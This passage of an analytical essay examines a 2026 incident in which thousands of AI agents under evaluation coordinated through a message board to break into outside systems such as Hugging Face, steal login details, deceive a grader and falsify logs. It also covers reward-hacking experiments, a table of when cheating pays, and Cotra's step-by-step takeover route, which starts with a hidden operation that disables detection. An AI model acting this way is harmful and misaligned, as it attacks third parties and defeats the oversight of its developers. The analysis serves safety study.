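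Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the way the test was scored was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour. In a later analysis, he and two co-authors point out that an agent that could not solve a task got the same failing grade whether it admitted this or got caught cheating. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian news article based on an October 2026 report in *Fortune*, describes their analysis.

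The effect of such scoring is easy to work out. Let a pass be worth 1, whether honest or not, and suppose that honest work has no chance of passing. Cheating then pays if its chance of going undetected is above the level in the last column:

| Score for admitting failure | Score for getting caught | Cheating pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 0.2 | −1 | 60% |

With the first kind of scoring, an agent loses nothing by trying to cheat, even if the attempt is hopeless, while with the last it needs to be fairly confident before it tries. But this was an evaluation, so its scores did not change the model's parameters. The scoring could have affected the agents only through what they believed about it, or because earlier training had used similar scoring. OpenAI's grader did not check for cheating, so it could not have penalized agents for getting caught.

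Financiarul also reports an experiment in which Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes in its tasks. The model became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in one security exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers. Because Anthropic chose what to reward, the experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than OpenAI's review of its own past training. It suggests that rewarding small shortcuts can be enough to make a model attack systems outside its assignment, at least in a simulation.

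### How far the evidence reaches

The behaviour may be less typical than the headline numbers make it look. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, the 1,200 on the message board were 4% of them. That share would not measure how many agents were inclined to misbehave, because agents that solved their tasks had no reason to look for help, and others may have searched without finding the board. Nearly all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied came from searches for agents that had used the board or taken part in the intrusion. The finding that more than 90% of agents joined the attack therefore applies to agents already on the board, where most of the others were attacking too.

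The agents also influenced each other, so the incident is closer to one event than to 700 separate decisions. Many copies of a model are normally unlikely to work towards the same harmful end if their aims are inconsistent. Here, agents with different tasks came to share an aim because they all believed they faced the same obstacle, and they could recruit each other through the message board. An estimate based on agents working alone would not have accounted for this influence.

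It isn't clear how much the internal model's training for persistence mattered, because the published accounts do not give the number of agents launched from each model. If OpenAI launched equal numbers, agents based on the internal model were 19 times as likely to be involved as those based on Sol. If 95% of the launched agents used the internal model, agents based on either model were equally likely to be involved. Agents based on Sol, a publicly available model, did take part, so the behaviour was not confined to the internal research prototype.

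On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. This model came from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major release, but had different final training.

Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the attack, could not read transcripts that each ran to millions of words, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They caught these copies making errors and uncritically adopting the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published account, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

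The two accounts appear to disagree about whether the agents' attempts to falsify records of their own actions succeeded. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries, all of them small and obvious tests, in about 7% of the transcripts they had been given. The accounts may refer to different copies of the logs, but neither explains the difference.

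Safeguards seem to have a large effect. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into outside systems while attempting ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary customers get. A single-minded optimiser would ignore such instructions unless they affected its chances of success, so this is further evidence that the inclination depends on circumstances.

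The reduction is less reassuring when companies run thousands of agents. If one agent in 25 would break into other systems without the safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would make that one in 2,500, or 12 agents out of 30,000. In July, a single request for help was enough to start the main message board. OpenAI also describes the experiments as preliminary.

People had chances to intervene earlier. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and they decided they did not need to stop it. titotal's argument that developers will delete systems that misbehave assumes somebody recognises the misbehaviour. OpenAI did shut down the internal model and lock away its parameters in late July, but by then it had trained and tested the model for weeks while the warning signs accumulated.

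### Other cases in 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had also broken into other organisations' systems. According to Financiarul, *Fortune* counted more than 100 incidents in which agents from major developers left their test environments and attacked outside organisations' systems, including websites of US government agencies. The count doesn't measure how often agents behave this way, because it leaves out runs without an incident.

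*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports on simulated tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A pre-release version of Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Astra ran without OpenAI's usual security filters, so its rate does not show how often the released version would do the same.

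At the end of September, OpenAI announced that it would not release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and Financiarul reports that it gave safety concerns as the reason. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision supports Katja Grace's argument that companies will not want to sell systems that pursue goals too relentlessly, but only in part, because OpenAI had already trained the model. The July attack came from a model the company never intended to sell, so customers' preferences could not have prevented it.

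### Cotra's reading and its rival

Six months before the July incident, a typical case of cheating involved one agent editing a test or finding an answer file. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked together for days on ways to undermine a grader and cover their tracks. Cotra, one of the three investigators, speaking for herself, felt that the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover compared with those earlier cases.

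In the route to takeover that Cotra has in mind, agents would first set up a hidden operation on an AI company's computers and disable whatever might detect it. They would bring newer and more capable models into the operation. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents would gain control of how its later systems were built. Governments and armies might by then depend on those systems too. Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months, but she does not predict a takeover in that time.

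The rival reading is that the agents were only trying very hard to finish a task, and that they communicated, hid information and deceived the grader because it helped them do so. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* similarly treats Hugging Face as a shortcut to a good score rather than a target in its own right. If this reading is correct, the remedy is better tasks, better scoring and stronger barriers around the agents.

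Much of the evidence fits the rival interpretation. Almost all the agents that joined in the busiest hour wanted information about the grader, and their attempts to falsify records were aimed at the grader. They rarely reasoned about hiding anything from people, and they wrote openly about their deceptions in reasoning that people could read later. A group trying to gain lasting control of OpenAI would have had strong reasons to be more discreet.

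But the rival reading is less reassuring than it seems. As Omohundro argued, even a harmless goal can give a system reasons to seek access and resist interference. These agents acquired stolen login details, sought control of shared systems and worked around security checks, and they could have done all of this only to pass a test. Cotra agrees that they were not trying very hard to be sneaky, but she worries that they could have been if they had expected people to look.

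The two readings differ most over whether such efforts would outlast the task that prompted them. A hidden operation is useless to an agent whose only aim ends with its own run. Several facts suggest that the agents' aims extended further. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a successor with the same task and more computing time. Some agents worked to increase the group's general abilities, with no clear benefit to their own tasks. Agents that arrived after 13 July found the board again and adopted its customs.

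All of this still took place among agents facing the same kind of test, so it doesn't show that they had a goal beyond the test. The behaviour could have come from a trained habit of cooperating, strengthened by a message board full of requests for help. An agent with that habit might keep a hidden operation going simply because other agents asked it to. The hidden operation that worries Cotra could then continue without any member having a long-term plan of its own, provided that enough new agents were willing to join, as most of those that found the board in July were.
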